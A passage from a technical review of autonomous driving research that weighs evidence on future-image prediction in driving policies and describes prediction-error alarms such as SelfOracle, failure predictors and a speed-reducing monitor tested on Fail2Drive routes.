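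None of these nine policies is designed to predict future images, so their results are not evidence for or against this approach. The results do show how much room for improvement remains, and some of that improvement is possible without a new policy. *AutoAgent0* raised the success rate of SparseDriveV2, one of the eight, from 48.8% to 63.6% by using its full software, which can also propose a way around an obstacle.

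Settling whether image prediction reduces near misses would require training the same policy with and without it, driving both versions in closed loop at the same average speed, and counting conflicts and near departures per kilometre. Each experiment so far has done only part of this. Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of predicting frames in the driving stage, but tested it in open loop. Fang and colleagues compared training with and without prediction in closed loop, but they scored whole routes, and their full method was worse at emergency braking than two other models. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports better collision and time-to-collision results over 1,000 closed-loop scenes. However, the company had trained the policy by reinforcement learning inside a learned simulator, so the gain comes from practice and the comparison doesn't test image prediction within the policy.

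### Prediction error as an alarm

An image model can also help without choosing any action. If a model trained on ordinary driving suddenly reproduces the camera image badly, the car is probably somewhere unfamiliar, and a warning could bring in a human or a backup system. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) built such an alarm, SelfOracle, for cloned lane-keeping policies.

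One kind of SelfOracle network compresses and rebuilds the current image, and another predicts it from the frames before it. For both, the error is the average squared difference between the pixels of the real image and the network's version. SelfOracle fits a probability curve to the errors from normal driving and sets its threshold so that normal frames exceed it only at a chosen rate, for example one in 10,000. At ten frames a second, that rate would mean a false alarm about every 17 minutes. SelfOracle also tracks the trend in the errors to warn before the car gets into trouble.

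In 72 simulated drives, SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and road departures, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. Stocco and colleagues caused the failures by adding rain, snow or darkness that the policy had never trained on. Such conditions make the image differ from the training images well before the car leaves its lane.

Drift is harder to detect this way. When a car is half a metre off its line on a sunny day, its camera shows a familiar road from a slightly unusual position, which a good image model may reproduce easily. Drift also leaves less time for a warning. With the uncorrected 0.2° bias, the example car goes from the middle of its lane to the marking in 1.8 seconds, so a six-second warning would have to come before the drift began.

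Another approach is to predict the policy's mistakes. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to predict from recent video, speed and steering whether a driving policy would differ from the human by more than a set amount in the next two seconds. They trained the policy and the failure predictor on separate recordings, because a policy makes too few errors on its own training data to provide enough examples of failure. Like SafeDAgger's second network, the failure predictor learns where the policy and the human disagree. But all of its recordings show states that a human driver reached, so it isn't trained on situations where the car has already drifted.

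The car must also respond well to an alarm. *AutoAgent0* tests a monitor that slows the car when the policy is unsure which of its candidate paths is best. On 160 Fail2Drive routes, the monitor lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 46.3%. The full software, which looks for another manoeuvre when it rejects a path, reached 83.8%.
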